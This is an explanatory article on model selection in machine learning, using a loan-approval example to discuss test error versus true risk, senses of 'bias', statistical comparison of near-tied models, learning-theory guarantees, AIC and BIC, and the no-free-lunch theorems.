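# Is there a single best model? Ambiguity, values and model selection in machine learning

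## How a model is chosen and what "best" can mean

In machine learning, a computer derives rules for prediction from examples instead of following rules written by hand. A developer gives past cases with known outcomes to a learning algorithm, a procedure for fitting rules to data. The algorithm returns a model, a trained rule that makes a prediction about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay or an X-ray shows a fracture. Developers usually train many models, with different algorithms and settings, and then keep the one that scores best on cases not used in training, a step called model selection. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of one best model for a given body of data, and about how developers should choose when several do equally well.

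The practice of ranking models by score owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how DARPA had funded artificial-intelligence projects that delivered little of what they promised. In the late 1980s the agency adopted a stricter arrangement, in which researchers used public data to build models for a concrete prediction problem and were scored on data they had not seen. Beating the best previous score on a shared problem is now the usual way to justify a new method.

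### One selection from start to finish

Suppose a lender has records of 5,000 past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew about the applicant (income, debts, years in the current job) and whether the borrower repaid. The lender splits the records at random into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the next steps. The learning algorithm fits several models to the training records, each with different settings that it cannot learn from the data, such as the maximum number of successive questions in a decision tree. Each model then predicts the outcomes of the 1,000 validation applicants, and the lender keeps the settings that gave the best predictions. The lender uses those settings to train a new model on the training and validation records together,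 then scores it once on the test records to estimate how well it will do on future applicants. Many developers then train a final model on all 5,000 records, which usually helps a little but leaves no data for checking the model they deploy.

The test records must not be used to choose the model, because the highest score among several candidates tends to overstate the winner's true accuracy. If ten candidates all had a true accuracy of 85% and made their mistakes independently, the highest score among them on 1,000 applicants would still average about 86.7%. Public benchmarks carry this risk. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes their method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking all models on the test part.

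Scoring also needs a loss function, which sets how much each kind of error counts. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the share of predictions that are wrong. A lender may prefer a different one, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer. If approving a defaulter costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, a formula in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) implies that the lender should approve only applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 5/6. If both errors counted equally, the cut-off would be 1/2. The best rule for approving loans therefore depends on the loss function, even when the applicants and data are the same.

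### Four meanings of "best"

"Best" usually means lowest error on the test set. Anyone with the data can verify this error, but it measures performance on only 1,000 particular people, and the lender cares about the next 10,000. The lender therefore needs a model with low true risk, which is the expected loss on new cases from the same source as the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which test error is a fair estimate of true risk. The test data must be independent of the models, each case must be a separate draw from one unchanging source, and there must be enough cases. The lender can ensure independence, but an unchanging source is harder to secure. A recession changes who defaults, and the records cover only people to whom the lender once gave a loan, so they may provide little information about the kind of applicant it used to turn away.

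A model can also be best in the sense that it has the lowest true risk in its model class, the set of models the learning algorithm can choose from. For example, one class contains every rule that takes a weighted sum of an applicant's income, debts and years employed and approves anyone above a cut-off. Nobody can observe which model in the class has the lowest true risk, but under certain conditions learning theory guarantees that the selected model's true risk will be close to the lowest.

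If the choice isn't restricted to a class of models, the best model is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest true risk of any possible model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates it with the task of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Given data on the whole population, the best rule predicts whichever sex is more common at each ring number, which is male up to eight rings and female from nine. No rule based on rings can beat it, but it is still wrong very often because the two sexes are nearly equally common at most ring numbers. Similarly, if two loan applicants have identical records and only one of them repays, every possible model gets one of them wrong.

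A standard formula, found for example in *Computational Challenges in Non-parametric Prediction of Bradycardia in Preterm Infants* (2020), connects the chosen model, the best in its class and the Bayes-optimal predictor. Write R(h) for the true risk of the chosen model h, R(class) for the lowest true risk in the class, and R* for the Bayes-optimal risk. Then

R(h) − R* = [R(h) − R(class)] + [R(class) − R*].

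The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. If the lender's model misclassifies 15% of new applicants, the best weighted-sum rule 14% and the Bayes-optimal predictor 11%, the estimation error is one percentage point, from not picking the best rule in the class, and the approximation error is three, from considering only weighted-sum rules. A richer class reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because the lender must use the data to choose among more candidates.

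Finally, some people call a model best when it correctly describes how the data arise, in this case why people default. A model can predict well without doing this. If only errors are counted, a model that gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying scores just as well as one that gives the true figure of 90%, because both predict repayment. Infinitely many different functions can yield the same Bayes-optimal predictor. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that, in practice, scientists mostly build machine-learning models without drawing on the theory of the field they study.

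There may be no correct description for a model to find. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues against the assumption that social data come from a true probability distribution that models then approximate. If this is right, the same problem applies to true risk and the Bayes-optimal predictor, since both are defined by averaging over that distribution. They would then be idealisations, simplifications that people know to be false but use because they help reasoning, as a physicist uses a frictionless plane. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that machine-learning models in science are themselves highly idealised toy models, and that scientists can learn from them even where they do not resemble what they model.

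### Three meanings of "unbiased"

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average value over many repetitions and the true value. Accuracy on the training data is biased upwards because a model can memorise its training cases. Bias does not always lead to the wrong choice of model. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If every estimate is ten points too low, the ranking is still correct, but the accuracy that the developer reports for the best model is wrong.

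Inductive bias, by contrast, is the set of assumptions a learning algorithm uses to go beyond its data. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, point out that many models are consistent with any data set, so choosing one requires a preference held in advance. Part of that preference lies in the type of model and part in the objective that ranks competing versions. The lender's weighted-sum rules, for instance, assume that an extra thousand in debt counts the same at every income. An algorithm without any inductive bias could only repeat its training records. The term is not a criticism, as Sterkenburg also stresses in *Values in Machine Learning*, although an assumption can be a poor one for the problem at hand. *Turning biases into hypotheses through method* (2021) proposes that developers state such assumptions openly as hypotheses, instead of attending only to predictive scores.

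In public debate, "biased" usually means unfair to a group, and such unfairness can be defined in several ways. Sterkenburg recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Critics faulted it because its rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between groups. Later work showed that it met another standard, under which people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. No model can meet both standards except in trivial cases.

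A single model can be unbiased in one sense and biased in the others. The lender's test may give an unbiased estimate of 85% accuracy for a model with the inductive bias of weighted sums. If 30 of that model's 150 mistakes fall on one group of 500 applicants and 120 on another, it is 94% accurate for the first group and 76% accurate for the second.

### Two models and 1,000 applicants

Suppose two teams each give the lender a model, and the lender scores both on the same 1,000 test applicants. Model A is correct for 850 of them and model B for 846. Under the usual procedure, the lender chooses model A.

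The margin between A and B is far smaller than the sampling noise. The standard error, which measures how much accuracy typically varies from one test sample to another, is √(p(1−p)/n) for accuracy p on n cases. For A that is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000), or about 1.1 percentage points, and for B it is nearly the same. The 95% intervals are roughly 82.8% to 87.2% for A and 82.4% to 86.8% for B.

We also can't tell from the scores how alike the models are. Because the outcome is yes or no, A and B disagree about an applicant exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let b be the number of applicants only A gets right, and c the number only B gets right. A gets four more right than B, so b − c = 4, and the models disagree about b + c = 4 + 2c applicants. The smallest possible c is 0, and the largest is 150, because A gets only 150 applicants wrong. The models can therefore disagree about anywhere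 from 4 to 304 applicants.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least disagreement | 846 | 4 | 0 | 150 | 4 |
| Most disagreement | 696 | 154 | 150 | 0 | 304 |

The two accuracy figures are the same in both rows. In the row with the least disagreement, A and B are nearly the same model, but in the row with the most, almost a third of the applicants would get a different answer if the other team had won.

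Overlapping intervals are only a crude check here, because both models were tested on the same people. A four-point lead on a shared exam is better evidence than a four-point lead on two different exams. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) covers this point in detail. A sharper method, McNemar's test, ignores the cases on which the models agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Raschka illustrates the difference this can make with two pairs of models, each pair tested on 10,000 cases and with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6%. The disagreements split 11 to 1 in one pair, which chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004), and 25 to 15 in the other, which chance easily could (p ≈ 0.11). The sharper test doesn't change the conclusion for the lender, because even a split of 4 to 0 has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125 if the models are equally good,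 and every other split that the scores allow is weaker evidence.

A different loss function could reverse the result. Say A wrongly approves 90 defaulters and wrongly refuses 60 good borrowers, while B wrongly approves 70 and wrongly refuses 84. If a default costs five times as much as a lost customer, A's mistakes cost 510 units and B's cost 434.

The loan figures are invented, but current leaderboards show the same pattern. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal research, GLM-5.2 passed 31.2% of 413 questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 30.8%. Their results differed on 104 questions, of which GLM-5.2 passed 53 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the other 51. Only two of the twelve neighbouring pairs on that leaderboard differ by more than chance would readily explain. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on 100 programming tasks, the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, leads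 GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from −1.4 to +9.7, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the lower score on 41 tasks.

### What the data leave open

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the data fit several incompatible models. It can arise even when the data contain no noise. Suppose every defaulter in the training records had both high debts and a short job history, and every reliable borrower had neither. A rule based only on debts and a rule based only on job history both fit perfectly, but they give different predictions for an applicant with high debts and twenty years in the same job. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) notes, infinitely many models always fit the data. In the strict logical sense, then, the problem never goes away, though whether any of the alternatives should be taken seriously is a separate question.

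The model-data gap is the difference between what the data establish and what a chosen model predicts. The lender's data establish that A and B are each right about 85% of the time. Model A goes further by giving a definite answer for every applicant, including those for whom B gives the opposite one. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace such gaps to two losses of information. Any record simplifies the world, and collecting more records of the same kind does not fix that. A finite sample also represents its source only roughly, though more data help with this. Developers' choices fill the remaining gap. Some choices are deliberate, such as an adjustment for fairness. Others follow convention, and a few are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws.

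When the data support several models about equally well, is one of them still the best, and if not, how should we choose among them? The answer depends partly on what "best" means. One model almost always has the lowest test error, but it may not have the lowest true risk, let alone describe the world correctly. The answer also depends on the empirical questions of how much good models disagree and whether more data would make them agree.

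Defenders of standard selection answer that there are sound epistemic reasons, meaning reasons concerning truth and accuracy, to choose by measured performance. They add that little is lost by choosing any one of several nearly tied models, and that data can remove much of the disagreement. Critics reply that the single optimal or unbiased model is an idealisation, and they can cite *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reports that many real data sets admit many equally good models. Others, including the philosopher Karaca, hold that social values are integral to building and evaluating a model, because someone has to judge which errors would do the most harm.

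## The case for choosing one model by measured performance

The lender wants a model with low true risk but can only measure errors on the records it has. Defenders of standard selection argue that choosing by measured error is a reliable way to get low true risk, and they can state how reliable it is. Their argument comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples succeeds. It doesn't assume that any of the candidate models is a true description of the world. Sterkenburg notes that machine-learning textbooks give epistemic reasons like this for many other design choices too.

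### Why low measured error is a good guide

The basic rule, empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the model in a given class with the lowest average loss on the data. The lender applies this rule twice, first to fit each model and then to compare the fitted models on the validation records. In the comparison, the model class is the list of fitted models.

A model chosen from many may have scored well by luck. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) quantify this risk for a finite class of models, assuming that each case is drawn independently from one unchanging source and that the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1.

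The argument begins with a single model, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the model's measured error on m examples differs from its true risk by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.023, this bound is about 1 in 20,000.

With many models, the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. For 1,000 models the sum is 1,000/20,000, or 5%. In general, write |H| for the number of models in the class H and δ for the acceptable probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, measured error and true risk differ for every model in H by at most

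√( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m ).

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 0.023.

Suppose the selected model has a measured error of 15%. Its true risk is then at most 17.3%. The best model in the class must also have a measured error of at least 15%, since otherwise the rule would have picked it, so its true risk is at least 12.7%. The selected model's true risk is therefore at most 4.6 percentage points higher than the best model's.

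The number of models has little effect on the margin because the formula uses only its logarithm. With a million models instead of 1,000, the margin rises from 0.023 to 0.030. Developers can therefore try many candidates, provided they fix the list before they see the scores. Extra data reduces the margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many examples.

The guarantee is weak for small data sets. A lender with ten candidates and 1,000 validation records gets a margin of 5.5 points, so the winner could in principle be almost 11 points worse than the best candidate. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible source of data. In the earlier example of ten equally good models that made independent mistakes, the winner's score was too high by only 1.7 points on average.

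### Infinite classes and the limits of the guarantee

The formula doesn't work for an infinite class, such as the weighted-sum rules, whose weights can take any value. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got around this by measuring how flexible a class is instead of counting its members. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For example, one class contains every rule that approves anyone whose income is above some cut-off. A single applicant can be approved or refused by choosing a suitable cut-off, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs.

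Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that measured error is a good guide to true risk for a whole class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. The margin of error is then proportional to √((VC dimension − ln δ)/m), so simpler classes have better guarantees. Taken to the extreme, this would favour a class with only one model, which leaves nothing to learn.

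The guarantee limits the estimation error but not the approximation error, so it doesn't prevent the class from being too simple. Developers have to pick a class that they expect to contain good models, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm can avoid making an assumption of this kind. Measured error offers a check on the choice. If every weighted-sum rule predicts badly, the chosen rule will probably have a high measured error, and the lender can try a richer class.

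Developers can also use the data to help choose the class. In structural risk minimisation, they order several classes, usually from simple to complex, and add to each model's measured error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. They then choose the model with the lowest total. Sterkenburg shows that the guarantee depends on how the classes are ordered. If a developer puts straight-line rules ahead of quadratic ones, the guarantee becomes tighter when the best rule is a straight line and looser when it isn't, and nobody knows beforehand which is the case.

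There is also doubt about how much of this theory applies to current AI. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2023) acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks, which are extremely flexible, do well on new cases. The result for finite classes still applies when developers compare finished networks on held-out data, because it doesn't depend on how they produced the networks.

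The 95% in the guarantee describes the procedure. Of all the data sets the lender might have drawn, at least 95% would put every model within the margin. To conclude anything about the data set it has, the lender needs a further step, such as R. A. Fisher's reasoning that either the margin holds or something rare has happened. Sterkenburg points out this gap but accepts that such guarantees justify the method.

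The lender can therefore expect a model with nearly the lowest true risk in its class, but other models may have a risk just as low. Empirical risk minimisation doesn't specify which model to choose when several tie for the lowest measured error, and Sterkenburg notes that the analysis holds however the tie is broken. The guarantee also doesn't rule out large disagreements between models about individuals, like those possible between models A and B.

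### AIC and BIC

Statisticians often have too little data to hold any back. They can instead score each candidate on the same data they used to fit it, and add a penalty for flexibility. The candidates here are statistical models, families of probability distributions with adjustable numbers called parameters. The two best-known scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

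AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the best-fitting member of the family, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln n to BIC, so BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily when there are eight or more cases.

Suppose the lender fits two statistical models of repayment to 1,000 loans. One uses income and debts, and the other adds years employed.

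| Statistical model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debts | 3 | −400 | 806.0 | 820.7 |
| Income, debts and years employed | 4 | −398 | 804.0 | 823.6 |

The larger statistical model has the better AIC and the smaller one has the better BIC.

AIC and BIC serve different aims. AIC estimates how far the fitted distribution is from the true one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. A small divergence means good predictions for new cases. A true statistical model doesn't always predict best, because with little data its extra parameters may be badly estimated. Romeijn explains in *Inherent Complexity* that BIC approximates the probability that the statistical model as a whole gave to the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. The two scores needn't belong to rival schools, since statisticians motivate both with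 a Bayesian approach, which Kieseppä describes in *Statistical Model Selection Criteria and Bayesianism* (2001).

BIC is better suited than AIC to finding the true model. If two candidates both contain the true distribution, BIC will almost certainly select the simpler one once there is enough data, whereas AIC will sometimes select the larger one however much data there is. When the larger model has one unnecessary parameter, AIC selects it in about 16% of large samples, while BIC selects it in less than 1% of samples of 1,000 cases.

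No method has both advantages in full. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a 2005 proof by the statistician Yuhong Yang that any method sure to eventually find the true statistical model must predict slightly worse than the best possible method in some situations. Averaging the predictions of several statistical models doesn't remove the conflict. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) traces the conflict to a particular set of parameter values and shows that the two aims are compatible if those values can be ruled out.

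The loss may also be small. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested that perhaps no procedure could combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. In reply, *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) proposed a method that can switch from one statistical model to another as data accumulate, and showed that it combines those strengths in some cases. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, a selection method built on this idea finds the true statistical model and predicts optimally to within a factor of order ln ln n, where n is the number of cases. For a million cases, ln ln n is about 2.6.

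### Forster and Sober's defence of AIC

In *How to Tell When Simpler … Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) argued that Akaike's work lets us use data to choose what shape of curve to draw through a scatter of points. Philosophers had traditionally held that this was impossible, because a sufficiently wiggly curve fits any scatter perfectly. They thought the choice had to rest on a preference for simplicity, a background theory or prior probabilities. AIC uses the data to estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict, and this estimate is a reason to choose one shape over another. A family with fewer parameters is preferable when the additional ones would mostly fit noise, even if we don't value simplicity for its own sake or believe that the world is simple.

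Forster and Sober themselves raised the difficulty that someone who has seen the data could define a family whose only member is the wiggly curve through every point. This family has no adjustable parameters, so AIC gives it no penalty. Sterkenburg thinks this worry rests on a misunderstanding of such guarantees. They cover candidates fixed before anyone saw the data, so they don't cover a curve drawn to fit it.

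Romeijn has an objection that this reply doesn't answer. The example is modelling the number of accidents a car has in a year, given how far it was driven. Romeijn replaces the usual straight lines and parabolas with a family of waves that has two parameters, height and frequency. If the frequency is high enough, some wave passes as close as one likes to every data point. The family has no more parameters than the parabolas and fits far better, but it is useless for prediction, because moving one point slightly completely changes which wave fits best. Strictly speaking, AIC is undefined for this family, since infinitely many waves fit almost perfectly, but a good method should reject the family.

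Romeijn's solution gives each curve a prior probability and judges the family by how well all its members do, weighted by those probabilities. One new point then rules out nearly all the waves that had fitted well, so the family scores badly. For yes-or-no predictions, VC dimension reveals a similar problem without using priors. It is infinite for rules based on sine waves, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough measure of flexibility.

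Others doubt how far the lesson extends. Norton, in *Model Selection*, argues that there is no universal principle of parsimony and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the particular case. Sterkenburg reports a consensus that AIC cannot explain, for instance, why astronomers were right to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy. These doubts matter less to the lender, who needs to tell a pattern from noise in a sample, the kind of problem Akaike addressed.

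### Different selections from the same data

AIC and BIC don't determine which of the two to use, and Sterner and Lidgard (2024) argue in *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* that the data cannot always determine it either. Scientists with the same data and the same candidate models can select different models because they disagree about whether the true distribution is among the candidates. If it is, BIC will select it given enough data, and BIC's predictions will improve as fast as those of any method. If it isn't, AIC's predictions will improve faster than BIC's.

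When the evidence on this point is unclear, scientists fall back on general beliefs about nature. The ecologist David Anderson, for instance, holds that no model fully represents reality. The statistician David Cox thought that a good model should usually be able to simulate data, since otherwise it is hard to see how nature could have produced the real data in a similar way. Sterner and Lidgard call the result the problem of unequal evidence. It differs from an ordinary tie because scientists may each find that the evidence clearly favours one candidate but disagree about which one.

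Their example comes from the fossil record. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most evolutionary change happens in rapid bursts when lineages split, with long periods of little change in between. To test it, palaeontologists measure a trait such as the width of a mammal's molars in successive layers of rock, then check whether the measurements fit a statistical model of stasis, of steady change in one direction or of a random walk. They have such data for several hundred lineages.

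In the 2000s, Gene Hunt introduced AIC to classify these lineages, choosing whichever statistical model scored best. Hopkins and Lidgard (2012) also required the best-scoring model to beat the runner-up by a set margin. Voje (2018) added tests of whether the chosen model's assumptions fit the data. Cullan and colleagues (2020) developed a method that controls the rate of false positives, which AIC does not. In one example by the economist Aris Spanos, choosing the model with the lower AIC score amounted to a test with an 18% false-positive rate, when the usual standard is 5% or less.

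For some traits, these methods give conflicting results. The example shows that the choice of method can matter, but not how much. Sterner and Lidgard say that the effect on the wider debate about punctuated equilibrium is unknown. They note that nobody had yet applied BIC to these data, so a conflict between AIC and BIC is only a possibility here.

Defenders could reply that we can test empirically whether the candidates include the true model. The parametricness index, for example, measures how far the selected statistical model outperforms the next smaller one. As the data grow, the index increases without limit if one candidate remains the best, and approaches 1 if larger and larger candidates keep outperforming the previous best. Sterner and Lidgard agree that such tests help, but the results can be intermediate, and a candidate can remain the best without being true.

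Another reply is to combine AIC and BIC. The Bridge Criterion, developed by Yang and collaborators, uses BIC if BIC keeps selecting the same statistical model when researchers resample the data, and AIC otherwise. This works well for any given true distribution as data accumulate, but it doesn't give the best protection against the worst case. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) confirms that no method that reliably finds the true statistical model can give that protection.

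The best reply is that people who want predictions can often avoid the question. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation holds whether or not the true model is among the candidates. If two analysts have selected different statistical models of repayment, they can compare the predictions on several thousand new loans without taking a view on how complex nature is. This solves most of the problem for a lender with plenty of data. It doesn't help the palaeontologists much, because they want to know what kind of process produced the fossils, and they can't collect thousands of new observations of an extinct lineage.

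### The argument from ties

Defenders also argue that choosing one model is reasonable even when several may be equally good. If two models have the same expected loss, the chooser loses nothing by picking either one. If they are nearly tied, picking the worse one increases the expected loss only slightly. For example, if model B's true error rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than model A's, a lender who picks B by mistake will make 40 more errors per 10,000 applicants.

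For someone who cares only about expected loss, this argument is correct by definition. But the choice of model may matter to the applicants even when it doesn't matter to the lender. Suppose A and B make mistakes at the same rates in use as in the earlier test, but a default costs the lender only 1.2 times as much as a lost customer instead of five times. Per 1,000 applicants, A's 90 wrong approvals and 60 wrong refusals then cost 90 × 1.2 + 60 = 168 units, and B's 70 and 84 cost 70 × 1.2 + 84 = 168. The lender has no reason to prefer either model, but if it uses B, it refuses 24 more people who would have repaid. If it uses A, it lends to 20 more people who will default, which may harm them as well.

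These models are tied only because the lender's loss function leaves out the applicant's losses from a refusal or a default. A defender of choosing by measured performance can accept this and add those losses, which would probably break the tie. The argument from ties is still valid, but it applies only after someone has decided whose losses count and how much.

Some ties would remain even if the loss function included everyone's losses. Suppose models A and B each wrongly approve 90 defaulters and wrongly refuse 60 good borrowers, but only 20 good borrowers are refused by both. If the lender chooses A over B, 40 good borrowers whom B would have approved are refused, and 40 whom B would have refused get loans. The lender's costs are the same either way, so whether each of these 80 people gets a loan depends entirely on a choice that makes no financial difference to the lender.

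The defender can reply that the applicant has no stronger claim to a loan than the people B would have refused, and that choosing B would not have reduced the number of mistakes. If the lender chose between the models at random, both groups had the same chance of approval. This is a good answer to the complaint that the lender should have picked B. It is weaker if most of the 40 people refused only by A belong to one social group, since average loss doesn't show whether mistakes are concentrated in one group. The lender also can't honestly tell the applicant that the evidence required a refusal, because an equally well-supported model would have approved her.

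Another problem with the argument is that the lender could use both A and B instead of choosing one. Suppose each model is right about 850 of 1,000 applicants and they disagree about 100. Since they are equally accurate, each is right in 50 of the disputed cases. A is right only half the time for these 100 people, compared with 89% of the time for the other 900. A lender who discards B can no longer tell which applicants are in the disputed group. If a loan officer could decide the disputed cases with 70% accuracy, total mistakes would fall from 150 to 130.

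## The case that a best or unbiased model is an idealisation

The guarantee for choosing a model by measured error holds only relative to a model class, and critics of the idea of a single best model start with how that class is chosen. They argue that every learning algorithm needs assumptions and that no set of assumptions suits every problem. Some add that there is no true distribution for a model to match when the data are about people.

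### Why a learner needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program without inductive bias cannot generalise beyond the cases it has already seen. To see why, suppose the lender asks applicants three yes/no questions: whether they have a high income, have been in their job for more than two years, and own their home. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of applicant. Assume all applicants of one type behave alike. A rule has to approve or refuse each type, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

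Now the lender learns how four of the types behave. Only 2⁴ = 16 rules fit what it knows. For each type it hasn't seen, 8 of those rules approve and 8 refuse. If the lender gives the 16 rules equal weight, approval and refusal are tied for every unseen type.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general formula. With n possible cases, k possible labels and m cases already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and for any unseen case, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign each label. More data leaves fewer rules but never breaks this tie, and neither does testing. Suppose the lender sets aside two of the four remaining types as a test and draws rules at random from the 16 until one passes. Four of the rules can pass, and on each of the last two types, two of them give one label and two give the other.

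A real lender is in the same position on a larger scale. Thirty yes/no questions give more than a billion types of applicant, and 5,000 records can cover at most 5,000 of them.

A bias breaks the tie between rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose the lender considers only rules that use a single question, plus the two constant rules, which approve everyone or no one. Of these eight rules, only "approve anyone with a high income" fits the outcomes in the table below. A second lender considers only rules that compare two answers, plus the two constant rules. This class also has eight rules, and only "approve anyone whose last two answers match" fits the same outcomes.

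| High income | Long in job | Owns home | Known outcome | Income rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | repaid | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | repaid | approve | approve |
| no | yes | no | defaulted | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | defaulted | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | unknown | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | unknown | approve | refuse |
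| no | yes | yes | unknown | refuse | approve |
| no | no | no | unknown | refuse | approve |

The lenders have the same data, equally small classes of rules and perfect fits, yet they disagree about every unseen type. Learning theory gives both the same margin of error and doesn't show which class contains a good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point with polynomials. Almost everyone would prefer the income rule here, since the matching rule would approve people with a low income, a new job and no home. That preference comes from background knowledge about borrowers, which the four records don't contain.

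### Two kinds of no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this reasoning to learning algorithms in general. They have a stronger and a weaker form, and people often cite one when they have shown only the other.

The stronger form, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, states that all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on unseen cases when all possible problems are given equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty breakfasts. Whatever method the person uses to guess from the earlier days, it makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. The average is 1.5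 mistakes in three guesses, the same as for guessing by coin toss.

Wolpert concluded that there is no prior reason to prefer cross-validation, which keeps the model that does best on held-out data, to "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst. If so, the lender's procedure is no more justified than its reverse.

The weaker form comes from statistical learning theory, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it in their textbook. Every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution on which another algorithm does well. Suppose an algorithm sees no more than half of the possible cases. If coin tosses decided all the labels, it would get half of the unseen cases wrong on average, which is at least a quarter of all cases. At least one particular labelling must be as bad as this average, so the algorithm's expected error on that labelling is at least 25%, whereas an algorithm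 that always returns that labelling makes no mistakes. The coin tosses are only a device in the proof, so the theorem doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. It also doesn't imply that all algorithms are equally good.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem because it amounts to assuming that every unseen case is a fifty-fifty guess, no matter how much one has observed. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, which is why all algorithms do equally well there. Wolpert had argued that people who trust an algorithm must first show that the real world favours it, since one could just as easily choose weights that favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is Wolpert's, because the theorem doesn't justify weighting all problems equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems.

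This objection is convincing, and it removes the case for treating cross-validation and its reverse alike. It also affects the philosopher Ravit Dotan's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem to a role for values in science. That argument relies on Wolpert's version of the theorem, although Sterkenburg thinks the weaker version would be enough.

The critics need only the weaker theorem, which still holds. Under it, every algorithm that works from data alone has a bias that suits some problems and not others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but deny that it undermines standard model selection. They argue that empirical risk minimisation and cross-validation take both data and a model class as inputs, and that the user states the bias openly by choosing the class. Relative to any class of limited flexibility, keeping the best-scoring model is provably better than keeping the worst. Sterkenburg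 calls this a model-relative justification and holds that no class has an absolute one.

The choice of class still needs support. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that any attempt to prove this from experience is circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober's reply that every inference from data needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one. The lender has to assume something about borrowers, such as that repayment rises with income, and it can look for evidence of that. The evidence will rest on further assumptions, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that a sceptic can keep asking for support. But the lender now faces specific questions that people who work in credit can argue about.

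### Whether one bias could suit nearly every real problem

The success of general-purpose models is a harder challenge for the critics. Engineers used to build separate systems for text, images and speech, but now use one design, the transformer, for all three. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this works because real problems share a structure that most possible problems lack.

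The structure is simplicity, which Goldblum and colleagues measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data are almost never simple in this sense. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. But Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels in most of the real data sets they tried. A learner that can represent complicated rules but prefers simple ones might therefore do well on most problems that people meet in practice.

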